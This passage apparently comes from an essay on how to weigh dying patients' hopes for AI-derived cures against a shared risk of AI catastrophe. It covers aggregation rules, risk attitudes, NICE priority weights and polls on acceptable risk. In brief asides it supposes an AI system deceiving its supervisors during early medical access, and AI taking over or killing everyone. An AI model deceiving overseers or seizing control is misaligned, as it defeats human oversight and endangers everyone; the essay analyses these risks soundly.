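| Average of everyone's limits | 2.95% | Yes |
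| Median limit | 0.5% | No |
| Majority vote | 30 for, 70 against | No |
| Unanimity | 70 objections | No |
| Drug regulator's approach | Each person decides | Yes for 30, no for 70 |

Averaging lets a percentage point of one person's tolerance offset a percentage point of another's. The two dying people make up 2% of the population but contribute 1.2 of the 2.95 points. Without them, the average would be about 1.8%. The faster pace would still pass at a 1% risk because of the 28, but at a 2% risk the two dying people would decide the outcome for everyone.

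Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If one of the 28 claimed to accept a 100% risk instead of 5%, the average would rise by 0.95 points. If all 70 cautious people responded by claiming to accept no risk, the average would fall by only 0.35 points, because their limits were already close to zero.

The median is the limit of the person in the middle, so one person's exaggeration would leave it at 0.5%. If all 70 cautious people claimed to accept no risk, the median would fall to zero, but it would rule out the faster pace either way. With only one level of risk to vote on, the median gives the same answer as a majority vote. Both rules count only the number of people on each side, so they would reject the faster pace even if the 70 barely minded it and the other 30 would die without it. They would also let 51 people who accepted the risk impose it on 49 who did not.

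The result of requiring unanimity depends on which course is the default. If speeding up requires everyone's agreement, any one of the 70 can block it, but if developers are already moving fast and slowing down requires everyone's agreement, any one of the 30 can block that.

### Adding up what people stand to gain or lose

None of these rules accounts for why people's limits differ. A theorem that the economist Harsanyi published in 1955 leads to a rule that does. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, describes a later, stronger version with three main assumptions. First, each person ranks policies by expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Second, if everyone prefers one policy to another, it is better. Third, if a policy turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, it is at least as good.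 Together with some weaker assumptions, these imply that society should choose the policy with the highest sum of individual expected utilities.

To apply this to the 100 people, suppose each person's utility is the number of years they live. Each person's limit is then the break-even risk for their own life expectancy.

| Group | Years at the slower pace | Years if the faster pace goes well | Highest acceptable risk | Change per person at a 1% risk | Change for the group |
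|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dying people | 1 | 2.5 | 60% | +1.475 years | +2.95 years |
| 28 older people | 9.5 | 10 | 5% | +0.4 years | +11.2 years |
| 70 younger people | 49.75 | 50 | 0.5% | −0.25 years | −17.5 years |

The total is a loss of 3.35 years, so the faster pace fails under Harsanyi's sum, although it passed under the average. The sum works like an average of everyone's limits, weighted by the years each person would have if all went well. The 70 have the most years at stake, and the weighted average is about 0.9%, just below the 1% risk.

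Two dying people can still change the result, but only if they have a lot to gain. If the cure gave them 20 years each rather than 2.5, their limit would be 95% and they would gain 37.6 years between them. The faster pace would then add about 31 years in total. A high limit affects the sum much less when the person has little to lose and only slightly more to gain.

The main objection to counting years in this way is that it leaves out people's attitudes to risk. A woman may value every year of her life equally and still prefer 40 years for certain to an even chance of 81 years or immediate death. Cibinel traces the objection to the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark, who argued that Harsanyi's utilities measure welfare only if people are neutral about risks to their welfare. Harsanyi's theorem does not show that people are or should be neutral about these risks.

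Agreement can also be misleading when people have different beliefs. Irene might favour speed because she thinks a cure is likely, although she also thinks catastrophe is quite possible. Sam might favour it because he thinks catastrophe is almost impossible, although he doubts there will be a cure. If Irene is right about the danger and Sam is right about the cure, the faster pace may be bad for both. Mongin (2017) calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity and treats it as a reason not to always follow unanimous preferences. Mongin and Pivato (2018) add that respecting people's unanimous preferences before the outcome is known is compatible with respecting their preferences over the outcomes themselves when the probabilities are known, but not when they are uncertain, as they are for AI.

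### How cautious to be on someone else's behalf

Officials who set the pace of AI development will not know most people's attitudes to risk. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, imagines choosing a treatment for an acquaintance whose attitude to risk you do not know. His shoulder hurts, and he is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm but give a pulled muscle some relief. You might choose heat for yourself, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for him, because you cannot expose him to a risk he might not take.

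She concludes that when we choose for another person, we should use that person's own attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. She would not change her mind if she learned that most people would choose heat, as long as a sizeable minority would refuse it. By that reasoning, a faster pace of AI development might not be justified even if a majority favoured it.

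In Buchak's theory, cautious people give the better outcomes less weight than their probability. A neutral person gives a 90% chance of success a weight of 0.9, while a cautious one might square the probability and give it 0.81. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2022) reports Buchak's view that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. Someone that cautious would give an even chance of success a weight of one sixth, which is 0.5 raised to the power of 2.585. The last row of the table uses this power to show the highest risk of immediate death that Irene would accept to live 20 years instead of one, and that Sam would accept to live 60 years instead of 50.

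| Attitude to risk | Irene | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 95% | 17% |
| Cautious (probability squared) | 78% | 9% |
| Close to Buchak's limit | 69% | 7% |

Even an extremely cautious Irene would accept a 69% risk. Her limit is high mainly because she has so little time left. A cautious official who knew only her diagnosis could therefore reach roughly the same conclusion as Irene about what is good for her.

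This difference matters for any rule that averages people's attitudes to risk. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), a survey of the debate, mentions a proposal to allow public risks that someone with the population's average attitude to risk would accept. In the 100-person example, the two dying people's 60% limits greatly raise the average limit, but the two would not distort the average attitude if they were as cautious as everyone else.

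The cautious course also depends on the person. For Sam it is the slower one. For Irene the slower course means certain death within a year, much as refusing surgery would in Bostrom's comparison. An official who considered only the worst result would still choose the slower course for her, because a catastrophe in the tenth month of the faster course would kill her two months sooner. That is a poor reason to give up a 90% chance of 20 more years, and Buchak does not want officials to consider only the worst case. For the population as a whole, waiting is cautious only if it makes a catastrophe less likely.

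It is hard to say exactly when caution becomes unreasonable. Buchak gives the example of a woman who never drives for fear of an accident, and so misses many good things in life. Her choices are consistent, but she gives the worst case too much importance. Sam would have to be far more cautious than Buchak allows to refuse a 0.5% risk for ten extra years of life. The 70 younger people would gain only a quarter of a year, so they can refuse anything above 0.5% without being unusually cautious. Someone who cares about humanity's survival as well as their own may also have a low limit on risk without being timid.

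The choice of risk attitude can reverse the decision. In the version of the example where the two dying people could live 20 years, the faster pace added about 31 years in total. If officials applied a risk attitude close to Buchak's limit to all 100 people, they would treat the 1% risk as about 2.6%, and the faster pace would be worse by the equivalent of about 28 years.

Buchak's principle does not require officials to do this when they know people's attitudes. It would require them to follow Irene's stated wishes, but Sam has also stated his, and they cannot follow both. As Mogensen points out, the principle covers only decisions made for one person.

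Its basis in intuition is also uncertain. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* cites a meta-analysis that found little relation between what people chose for others and what they predicted those others would choose. People were sometimes more cautious for others than for themselves and sometimes less. The paper also describes a disagreement between two philosophers about vulnerable people whose attitudes to risk are unknown. Hecht argues that taking a risk for them can be permissible if it might lift them above the threshold of a minimally decent life. Jonker argues that vulnerability is an especially strong reason for caution. Hecht's view seems to fit a dying patient better, because caution cannot protect a life that the disease will soon end.

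### Many separate risks or one shared risk

Even if officials knew everyone's attitude to risk, they would have to decide whether to apply those attitudes to each person's prospects or to the total result. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, discusses a similar question, which she calls the moral proxy problem, about machines such as self-driving cars. A machine might act for the individual who uses it, or for a designer or regulator who controls thousands of machines.

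In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and she thinks that is reasonable. Suppose, however, that a designer has to decide 100 such cases at once. The safe choice saves 100 people, while the risky choice saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Refusing the risky choice now looks far too cautious. Thoma concludes that a machine acting for the designer should be neutral about risk, while one acting for an individual user may be cautious.

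Whoever sets the pace of AI development decides for many people at once, as the designer does. But Thoma's argument for risk neutrality depends on accidents being independent, so that good and bad luck even out. When everyone shares the same risk of catastrophe, luck can't even out across people, because either everyone dies or nobody does. Repeating the gamble doesn't help, because the first catastrophe ends the series.

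Large numbers therefore give officials no reason to be risk-neutral about an AI catastrophe. Officials might have other reasons to be, such as a belief that every expected year of life should count equally. But they could also be cautious about the total without making the mistake that Thoma warns designers against.

### When respect for attitudes leads to a worse result

In *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022), the philosopher Simon Blessenohl describes a further problem with combining different attitudes to risk. He argues that a decision-maker must sometimes choose between an option that everyone likes less and an option that is sure to turn out worse.

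Suppose a hospital has two patients who will die at once without treatment, and one dose of each of two drugs. The safe drug gives 10 years of life. The risky drug has an even chance of giving 20 years or none. Clara is cautious and wants the safe drug, while Ben is bold and wants the risky one. Now suppose that the safe drug would give Ben an extra month, and that the risky drug would give Clara an extra month whether or not it works.

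| | If the risky drug works | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Give each patient the drug they want | Clara 10 years, Ben 20 years | Clara 10 years, Ben 0 |
| Swap the drugs | Clara 20 years and a month, Ben 10 years and a month | Clara 1 month, Ben 10 years and a month |

Swapping the drugs adds two months of life in total whether or not the risky drug works, and the gap between the two patients is the same. Clara and Ben would still both rather not swap. But if the hospital averaged their attitudes to risk and applied the average to total years of life, it would swap the drugs anyway, since even the most cautious person prefers two extra months for certain.

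The hospital could instead judge how good each plan is for each patient using that patient's own attitude to risk, and then combine the two answers. This would give both patients what they want, even though the total is sure to be lower. Mogensen thinks respect for people's attitudes requires this method, but shows that it conflicts with judging choices only by their outcomes. Cibinel responds that welfare is not all that matters, so an outcome can be better partly because people wanted the risk that led to it. *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* proposes comparing people's complaints, as contractualists do.

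Buchak's theory has the same problem. Nebel argues in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* that it recommends some choices that go against the unanimous preferences of rational people, and some that guarantee a worse distribution.

Blessenohl's conflict is less serious for an AI catastrophe than for the two drugs. It arises in the hospital because a swap moves the gamble from the patient who wants it to the one who does not. Nobody can move the risk of an AI catastrophe like this, because everyone bears it. If all 100 people had the same attitude to risk, averaging attitudes and combining personal valuations would give the same answer about a shared catastrophe. When attitudes differ, officials still have to decide how much weight to give each person's attitude.

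### Compensation, early access and separate rules

Compensating the people who lose by a shared decision can sometimes make it more acceptable. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* compares paying everyone at risk beforehand with paying the victims afterwards. Suppose falling aircraft debris has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring a farmer, and $500,000 would make up for the injury. A payment of 50 cents in advance has the same expected value as a promise of $500,000 if he is hurt. But if he were injured, it would be callous to tell him that the 50 cents had already compensated him.

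A government could compensate people for a faster pace only in advance, because nobody would be left to pay after an extinction. In the 100-person example, each of the 70 younger people loses a quarter of a year of expected life. At the $250,000 a year that Jones uses, they would need $62,500 each, or about $4.4 million in total. The other 30 people gain about 14 years in total, worth $3.5 million, which is not enough to cover that. If the cure let the two dying people live 20 years, the gains would be worth about $12 million, which is more than enough. Some of the 70 might still refuse the money, and paying them anyway would not mean they had consented.

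Compensation for a delay has different limits. Under Nozick's standard, full compensation leaves a person no worse off than they would otherwise have been. No payment can meet that standard for someone who dies, and money is of little use to Irene in her last year. A government could provide for her family or pay for her to join a trial. It could not identify most of the others who would die because of a delay, since many are not yet ill, but it could fund research into the diseases most likely to kill them.

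Early access to new treatments would address Irene's loss more directly. A developer that was holding back a finished system for testing could let medical researchers use it under supervision, and dying patients could be the first to receive any treatments the researchers found. This would work best if most of the danger came from wide release. It would be much less safe if the system could deceive its supervisors, and it would not help if the slowdown had stopped developers from building the system.

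Separate rules for different uses of AI could reduce the number of decisions that everyone has to share. Thoma discusses leaving some choices to individuals as a way for a state to stay neutral between reasonable views. For example, patients could decide for themselves whether to take a drug designed by a specialised AI tool, while a common rule governed the training of more capable general systems.

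In the 100-person example, suppose a separate medical programme gave the two dying people an extra year of life and the 28 older people an extra three months, at no risk to anyone else. The faster pace would then add only six months for the dying people instead of 18, and three months for the older people instead of six. The highest risk they would accept would fall from 60% to 20% for the dying people and from 5% to 2.5% for the older people. Both groups would still want the faster pace at a 1% risk, but the total loss across all 100 people from choosing it would grow from about 3 years to about 12, making it harder to justify imposing the risk on the other 70.

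## Priority for the sick, the young and future people

In Harsanyi's sum, a year of life has the same value whoever receives it. Prioritarians would give extra weight to whoever is worse off, but it is not obvious whether that is Irene or Sam. A catastrophe would also prevent later generations from existing.

### Bostrom's prioritarian argument

Bostrom argues that priority for the worse off favours launching superintelligence sooner. His argument runs as follows:

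1. A benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.
2. The old, the sick and the poor are worse off than other people.
3. They have less to lose from a catastrophe and more to gain from success.
4. The old and the sick are also less able to wait until the odds improve.
5. A policy that gives priority to the worse off should therefore launch earlier than one that counts everyone equally.

Faster AI development might not bring cures to poor people in time, because they often receive new medicines late. Combination therapy for HIV reached rich countries in 1996, but most Africans who needed it still lacked it ten years later. If cures from AI spread that slowly, poor people would face the risks of AI from the start but wait much longer than rich people for the cures.

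Bostrom finds that people in poor countries have fewer years to lose, on average, than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. The age difference narrows the gap in remaining life expectancy but does not close it.

Prioritarianism also differs from the idea that extra years lose value as a person gets more of them. A poor person usually gains more from a $100 note than a rich person does. But suppose the rich person has run out of cash, needs a taxi home and would gain just as much. A prioritarian would still give the note to the poor person.

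### Four ways to count a lifespan

The second step is hard to assess for the old, because a healthy 80-year-old has few years left but has already had a long life. Bostrom considers four ways to take lifespan into account, which can be applied to three people in a rich country. The effects of a faster pace are invented, but the child's loss is 2% of 80 years, based on two extra percentage points of risk.

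| | Years lived | Years left | Total | Effect of a faster pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dying 30-year-old | 30 | 1 | 31 | +30 years |
| Healthy 10-year-old | 10 | 80 | 90 | −1.6 years |
| Healthy 80-year-old | 80 | 9 | 89 | +0.5 years |

Suppose a community has one such 30-year-old, 30 such children and ten such 80-year-olds. A faster pace would add 35 years of life and take away 48, so it would do more harm than good if every year counts equally. The next table gives double weight to people who are badly off.

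| What makes a person badly off | Who gets double weight | Weighted total | Pace favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few years left | The 30-year-old and the 80-year-olds | +22 | Faster |
| Few years lived so far | The children | −61 | Slower |
| A short life in total | The 30-year-old | +17 | Faster |
| Dying before about 70, with later years counting for nothing | The 30-year-old | +24 | Faster |

The dying 30-year-old has a strong claim under every view except the one that counts years already lived, and Bostrom gives a good reason to reject that view. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30. A single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to give the 10-year-old the stronger claim just because he has lived fewer years, since both will die at 30 without the medicine.

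But most people who are close to death are old. If the community had 100 of the 80-year-olds and no dying 30-year-old, a faster pace would add 50 years of life and take away 48. Priority for people with few years left would then strengthen the case for speed. Considering total lifespans instead would make almost no difference, because the old people and the children can expect to live to nearly the same age. If years after 70 counted for nothing, the old people's gain would disappear and the slower pace would be clearly better.

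Bostrom thinks that judging who is worse off by total lifespan slightly favours speed in rich countries. If life expectancy keeps rising as it has recently, people who are now about 80 will have the shortest total lives, since today's children will benefit from decades of medical progress. The pattern is less clear in poor countries, where many children die. The case for speed would be stronger if a breakthrough in life extension were coming anyway, because people who died just before it would be much worse off than those who lived to see it.

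### Fair innings

The philosopher John Harris discussed the "fair innings" argument in 1985, and the health economist Alan Williams developed it in 1997. The idea is that everyone should have the chance of a normal lifespan, often put at about 70 years. On this view, someone who dies at 30 has had less than a fair share of life and someone who dies at 89 has had more, so the young should have priority when a health service cannot treat everyone.

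Bostrom separates this from what he calls the "full cup" view, that living much beyond 70 does a person little good. He rejects that view because old age now often brings illness, pain and loneliness, which AI might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

That study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it does not refute the fair innings argument. A person can accept that an 80-year-old has a lot to gain and still think that a child has a stronger claim. A catastrophe on the faster course would kill the child at about 11, while an 80-year-old who just missed a new treatment on the slower course would still have lived longer than most people do.

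Whether the fair innings argument favours caution depends on whether a "normal" lifespan means today's or the one people would have if AI greatly lengthened life. Bostrom notes that if people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably be 500 years. The child would probably live to receive the new treatments at either pace, but the 80-year-old might die just before they arrived and miss more than 400 years.

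Neither version supports using the argument against a dying 30-year-old. If Irene were 69 and both women had one year left, a fair innings view would give the younger woman more priority because she is much further from 70, while a view based only on years left would treat them alike.

### What England's health service decided

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new treatments the health service in England must fund. It measures health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in perfect health, or two years at half that quality.

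In 2009, NICE introduced a rule for patients near the end of life, according to OHE, a health economics research organisation. The rule gave about 1.7 times the usual weight to treatments that extended life by at least three months for people with less than two years to live. This let the health service buy expensive cancer drugs that it would otherwise have refused, but other patients received less care as a result.

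*NICE's new methods* cites an estimate that drugs approved under the rule between 2009 and 2011 gave late-stage cancer patients 12,401 QALYs a year. The same money would have given other patients between 18,330 and 27,496. Other patients therefore lost between 1.5 and 2.2 QALYs for each one the cancer patients gained. Weighting the cancer patients' QALYs by 1.7 would justify that trade at the lower estimate but not at the higher one.

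In January 2022 NICE replaced the rule with one based on severity. Its review had found little evidence that the public places special value on extending life near its end, and better evidence that people want priority for severe illness in general. NICE now compares the health that patients can expect with what other people of the same age and sex can expect, giving less weight to later years. A loss of at least 18 QALYs, or at least 95% of the expected total, gets a weight of 1.7, and a smaller loss of at least 12 QALYs, or at least 85%, gets 1.2.

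Under the old rule, a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old who each had a year to live could receive the same extra weight. Under the new rule, the 30-year-old would receive a weight of 1.7 because she would lose so many years. The 80-year-old could qualify only through the percentage test, because people over about 62 have fewer than 12 QALYs left to lose, according to *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights* by Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues.

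Wailoo and colleagues examined 555 NICE decisions. Of the earlier decisions that met the end-of-life rule, 91% would also have qualified for extra weight for severity. Most would have received a weight of 1.2 instead of 1.7, and the average for these decisions would have been about 1.28. NICE kept some priority for the dying and spread the rest among people with other severe illnesses.

### What the public wants for the dying

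Surveys give only weak support for giving priority to patients at the end of life. Shah, Tsuchiya and Wailoo (2015), in *Valuing health at the end of life*, asked 3,969 people in England and Wales to choose between patients. They concluded that the public may not support such priority at all, especially if other patients would gain more health. *Does the Public Prefer Health Gain for Cancer Patients* describes reviews covering 11 studies, of which six found little or no preference for patients near death, four found some and one found divided views. The results depended heavily on how researchers asked the question.

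People seem to care about severity, but only up to a point. In a survey with 990 complete responses, *Understanding Societal Preferences for Priority by Disease Severity in England and Wales* found that the typical value people placed on helping a patient rose with the share of health the patient would lose until that share reached about 65%, then levelled off. A patient who would lose nearly all their health would therefore get no more priority than one who would lose two-thirds of it.

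NICE also brought 30 members of the public together for ten hours of discussion in 2025. Most opposed giving extra weight to treatments that extend the lives of older people near death. Some preferred to spend the money on relieving pain, and some wanted everyone to have a "fair chance" at a long and healthy life. But when the group discussed giving priority to the young, many were uncomfortable with making older people lose out. Participants' views had changed a good deal once they learned that paying for one treatment means providing less of another.

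Thirty people are too few to represent a country, and a larger study is under way. NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the expected date for its final report.

This evidence only partly fits Irene's case. End-of-life drugs usually add months, whereas she hopes for 20 years, and the people in NICE's discussions gave higher priority to treatments that worked very well. Still, health policy gives little support for the very large weights that might be needed to justify a faster pace. In the earlier example with 63 million ill people, each had to count about 25 times as much as a healthy person, while NICE's highest weight is 1.7.

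### Counting people who do not yet exist

All these views compare people who are alive today. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), published more than 20 years before Bostrom's work on AI timing, considers how much the choice would matter to everyone who might live later. It estimates that the group of galaxies around our own could support 10²³ people, ten trillion times the population of a planet of ten billion. On that estimate, each second of delay in settling those galaxies would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives.

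Bostrom concluded from this that safety matters more than speed, although the argument appears to favor moving as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of what they could support, while extinction wastes all of it. By this reasoning, if humanity could last a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years, or one percent of that time.

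Bostrom had already recognized that the answer would differ on a person-affecting view, which has to weigh extinction against deaths from old age. This view also gives almost no weight to people born long after the choice. A year's delay would change who meets whom and when they have children, so different people would be born. The decision would therefore make hardly anyone in the distant future better or worse off.

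Bostrom's paper on AI timing focuses on living people, which Häggström calls "very uncharacteristic" of Bostrom. Bostrom had planned to include future people in the analysis too, but left that for later work that he says "might never get done".

The table shows how much a year's delay must reduce the risk of extinction to save more lives than are lost by waiting, and how long waiting would be worthwhile. It assumes that each year of delay results in 63 million deaths, the most possible at current death rates, and that the risk of extinction starts at 10% and falls by a fifth each year. For later generations, it assumes a constant population of eight billion and a lifespan of 80 years.

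| Lives that extinction would cost | Smallest worthwhile reduction in risk | How long to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 8.2 billion people alive today | 1 in 130 | 5 years |
| These and the next thousand years' people, about 108 billion | 1 in 1,700 | 16 years |
| These and the next million years' people, about 100 trillion | 1 in 1.6 million | 47 years |
| Bostrom's 10²³ people | 1 in 1.6 quadrillion | 140 years |

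When a delay reduces the risk only slightly, counting future people can change whether it saves more lives than it loses. If a one-year delay cut the risk from 10% to 9.5%, it would save an expected 41 million of the people alive today, fewer than the 63 million it would lose. Including the people of the next thousand years would raise the expected number saved to about 541 million.

Even someone who counts every later generation has a reason not to wait forever, because other disasters could happen in the meantime. Suppose nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers carry a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction each year, and successful AI would remove that risk. The best wait in the third row would then fall from 47 years to 24.

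### The case for people alive today

Some supporters of faster AI reject these calculations because nobody can predict what a policy will do over a million years. Economists disagree about the effects of housing policy over 20 years, and voters would not accept a terrible war for benefits in the distant future. On this view, a government should give most weight to what it can foresee, including the deaths that earlier cures could prevent.

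They also argue that an asteroid could end civilisation for good, whereas AI systems that killed everyone might build a civilisation of their own. If their lives were as valuable as human ones, the loss would be eight billion deaths rather than the whole future. Insisting on a human future would then be prejudice in favour of our own species.

This position allows some delays. Its defenders might accept a year's delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, which would save an expected 820 million people and lead to at most 63 million deaths. They would reject a decade's delay that cut the risk by one point, because it could lead to 630 million deaths while saving an expected 82 million people.

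The argument from unpredictability is weaker for extinction than for most policies. Nobody knows what humanity will be like in a thousand years, but if everyone dies, there will certainly be no later generations. It is less certain whether a delay would prevent extinction or just postpone it. If AI would eventually take over no matter what anyone did, a few years of safety work would have little effect on the distant future.

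The argument about AI successors depends on what they would be like. They might have no experiences, or they might suffer. Even a small doubt about their value matters because the future is so large. If there were a 99% chance that an AI civilisation would be exactly as good as a human one and a 1% chance that it would be worth nothing, extinction would still be equivalent to losing about a trillion lives in the table's third row. That would justify a year's delay for a risk reduction of one in 16,000. But an AI civilisation might also be better than a human one, and if that possibility offset the chance of it being worse, the case for delay would again depend on the people alive today.

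Many people would choose a position between the two extremes, giving future people some weight but less than people alive today. This compromise tends to have little effect because there are so many future people. If each person in the next million years counted for a thousandth as much as someone alive today, together they would still add as much weight as 100 billion present people, roughly the same as in the table's second row.

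### Grandchildren, parents and descendants

People alive today also care about the future. If everyone became infertile but still lived a long and happy life, most people would presumably think it a terrible loss. A person-affecting view can count this as a loss to those who hoped for children or wanted humanity to continue.

Bostrom thinks concern for living relatives roughly cancels out between old and young. He sees no obvious net effect from concern for friends either, since the very old have outlived many of their friends and young children have not yet met many people.

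Relatives' concern for each other cancels out only if they have similar amounts at stake. Suppose the healthy 80-year-old from the earlier example has two 10-year-old grandchildren and values a year of each child's life half as much as a year of her own. A faster pace gives her half a year but takes 1.6 years from each child, so she would rather wait. Her grandchildren would also rather wait, even if they cared about her as much as she cares about them, because she would gain less than each of them would lose.

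Now suppose the dying 30-year-old is the mother of one of these children. She gains 30 years from the faster pace, so concern for her child hardly affects her choice. The child loses 1.6 years but gains the equivalent of 15 years by keeping their mother, so both would choose the faster pace. Concern for relatives therefore tends to push a family towards the choice that suits the member with the most at stake, which is delay when the older members are healthy and speed when a parent is dying.

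Bostrom adds that prioritarians should wait slightly longer if they count old people's wish to protect younger relatives, since that wish gets extra weight when the interests of the old do.

Counting concern for relatives can also be unfair. If a life counted for more because other people cared about it, a dying woman with a large family would have a stronger claim to a cure than one with nobody. A government could avoid this by letting people consider their relatives when they say what pace they want, without adding the relatives' concern to the value of each life.

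## What risk people say they would accept from AI

Pollsters often ask whether AI is moving too fast, and sometimes how likely it is to wipe out humanity. Neither question measures how much risk people would take for a benefit such as a cure. A drug regulator would want to know this, but hardly anyone has asked people what probability of catastrophe they would accept for a stated benefit.

### Is AI moving too fast?

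According to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of US adults believe AI is developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. The pollsters interviewed 2,140 people between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Another 27% chose "about right", according to Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too fast", by 76% to 54%.

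In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found that 63% thought the pace was too fast, 19% were content with it, 2% wanted it faster, and 16% were not sure. Almost everyone in AP-NORC's poll gave one of three answers, so some of the people it counts as content may have no firm opinion.

Older people seem slightly more in favor of slowing AI down. YouGov (2026) found that 28% of American adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults, though majorities of all ages said "too quickly". Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* likewise reports that registered voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say that the use of AI was moving too fast. Bostrom's argument about self-interest suggests the reverse, but the pollsters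 asked about pace in general, without mentioning cures or catastrophe.

None of these pollsters reported results by health, and a general poll would include too few people near death to measure their views precisely. About 1.2% of American adults die in a year, so a sample of 2,140 would include only about 25 people in their last year of life, even if all of them were well enough to answer. The margin of error for a group that small is about 20 points.

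Almost two-thirds of Australians think AI is moving too fast, according to Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026). The campaign wants stricter rules, but its result is close to the American figures. Respondents worried most about jobs, privacy and criminal misuse, so many may not have been thinking of extinction when they said AI was moving too fast.

### How likely do people think catastrophe is?

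Roy Morgan (2025) surveyed 1,413 Australian adults by text message in October 2025, and 25% said AI presented a risk of human extinction within 20 years, up from 20% in 2023. If both Australian surveys are roughly right, at least two in five Australians think AI is moving too fast but do not believe it could wipe out humanity within 20 years.

Among Australians, 32% of those aged 25 to 34 saw a risk of extinction, compared with 21% of those aged 65 and over. If Americans are similar, fear of extinction does not explain why older Americans are keener to slow down AI development. However, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% could both answer yes to the question.

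In a 2023 survey described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. For the broadest version of the question, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when organisers asked the audience of a public event at Harvard a similar question, the median answer was in the range of 40 to 60%. People who attend such an event are probably more worried about the risk than most, so the choice of sample can change the result about tenfold.

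### What risk would be worth taking?

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes an Australian survey of 933 people that included the closest thing to a direct question about acceptable risk. Half said they would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

Narrow self-interest cannot easily explain that refusal. For someone with 40 years left, a gamble that offers 60 years but carries a 1% risk of immediate death would raise life expectancy by more than 19 years. They might refuse because they value later years less than earlier ones, but they would have to value them far less. In Bostrom's formula, γ, which measures this effect, would have to be about 0.975 instead of 0.26. A person with that γ would refuse a 2% risk of death even to double their lifespan, whereas patients with blocked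 leg arteries said they would accept several times that risk to avoid another procedure.

Some of the Australians probably cared about what a catastrophe would do to everyone else. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, which covers five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, found that people consider preventing extinction a priority for society. Others may have doubted that AI would deliver the benefits, or refused on principle to weigh a catastrophe against them.

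In Noetel's survey, 80% of respondents also said they would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority supported even a 50-year delay. As Noetel describes it, the question included the length of the delay but did not mention the cures that people might miss by waiting.

The earlier calculation assumed that nearly all the value of AI lies in living to see a successful launch. Launching now gives everyone a 95% chance of that, while waiting ten years gives survivors a 99.5% chance. On that assumption, waiting is worse for anyone with more than about a 4.5% chance of dying in those ten years, which includes nearly all Australians over 60. They make up about three in ten adults, so if the sample resembled the country, roughly a third or more of the respondents over 60 supported a delay that would shorten their own lives on average. They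 might have answered differently if the question had mentioned what they stood to lose.

Noetel concludes that AI already poses far more risk than the public will tolerate, because expert forecasters put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. He also reports that 94% of respondents say AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation. That is weaker evidence, since people usually ask for the highest standard on offer if nobody tells them what they would have to give up for it.

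Häggström expected most people to think such gambles mad. A reader of his newsletter disagreed, and thought that even a 20% risk deserved serious thought and doubted that most people would dismiss 1%. Häggström replied that this clashed with his experience of ordinary people, though he admitted that his evidence was anecdotal. The Australian result falls between their views, because people divided about equally at 1%. It does not show how many of those who accepted 1% would have accepted 20%.

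No known choice experiment has had people weigh cures or longer life against the risk of an AI catastrophe, and no known study of any design has presented that trade-off to patients. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a choice experiment on AI in which people chose between pairs of proposed regulations. One proposal might strengthen people's safety against AI harms and apply nationally, while the other strengthened innovation and applied internationally. The answers can show which aim people prefer, but the proposals included no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a maximum acceptable risk from them.

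### Aaronson's Faust parameter

In a February 2023 blog post, *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of existential catastrophe that a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

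The Faust parameter is the maximum risk a person would accept, so it depends on the benefit. Aaronson had in mind learning the true theory of gravity and the nature of consciousness, not curing cancer. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the risk a person would accept from continued AI development as a whole. Someone might accept an enormous risk for a cancer cure and almost none to find out what came before the Big Bang, and would then have a different Faust parameter for each.

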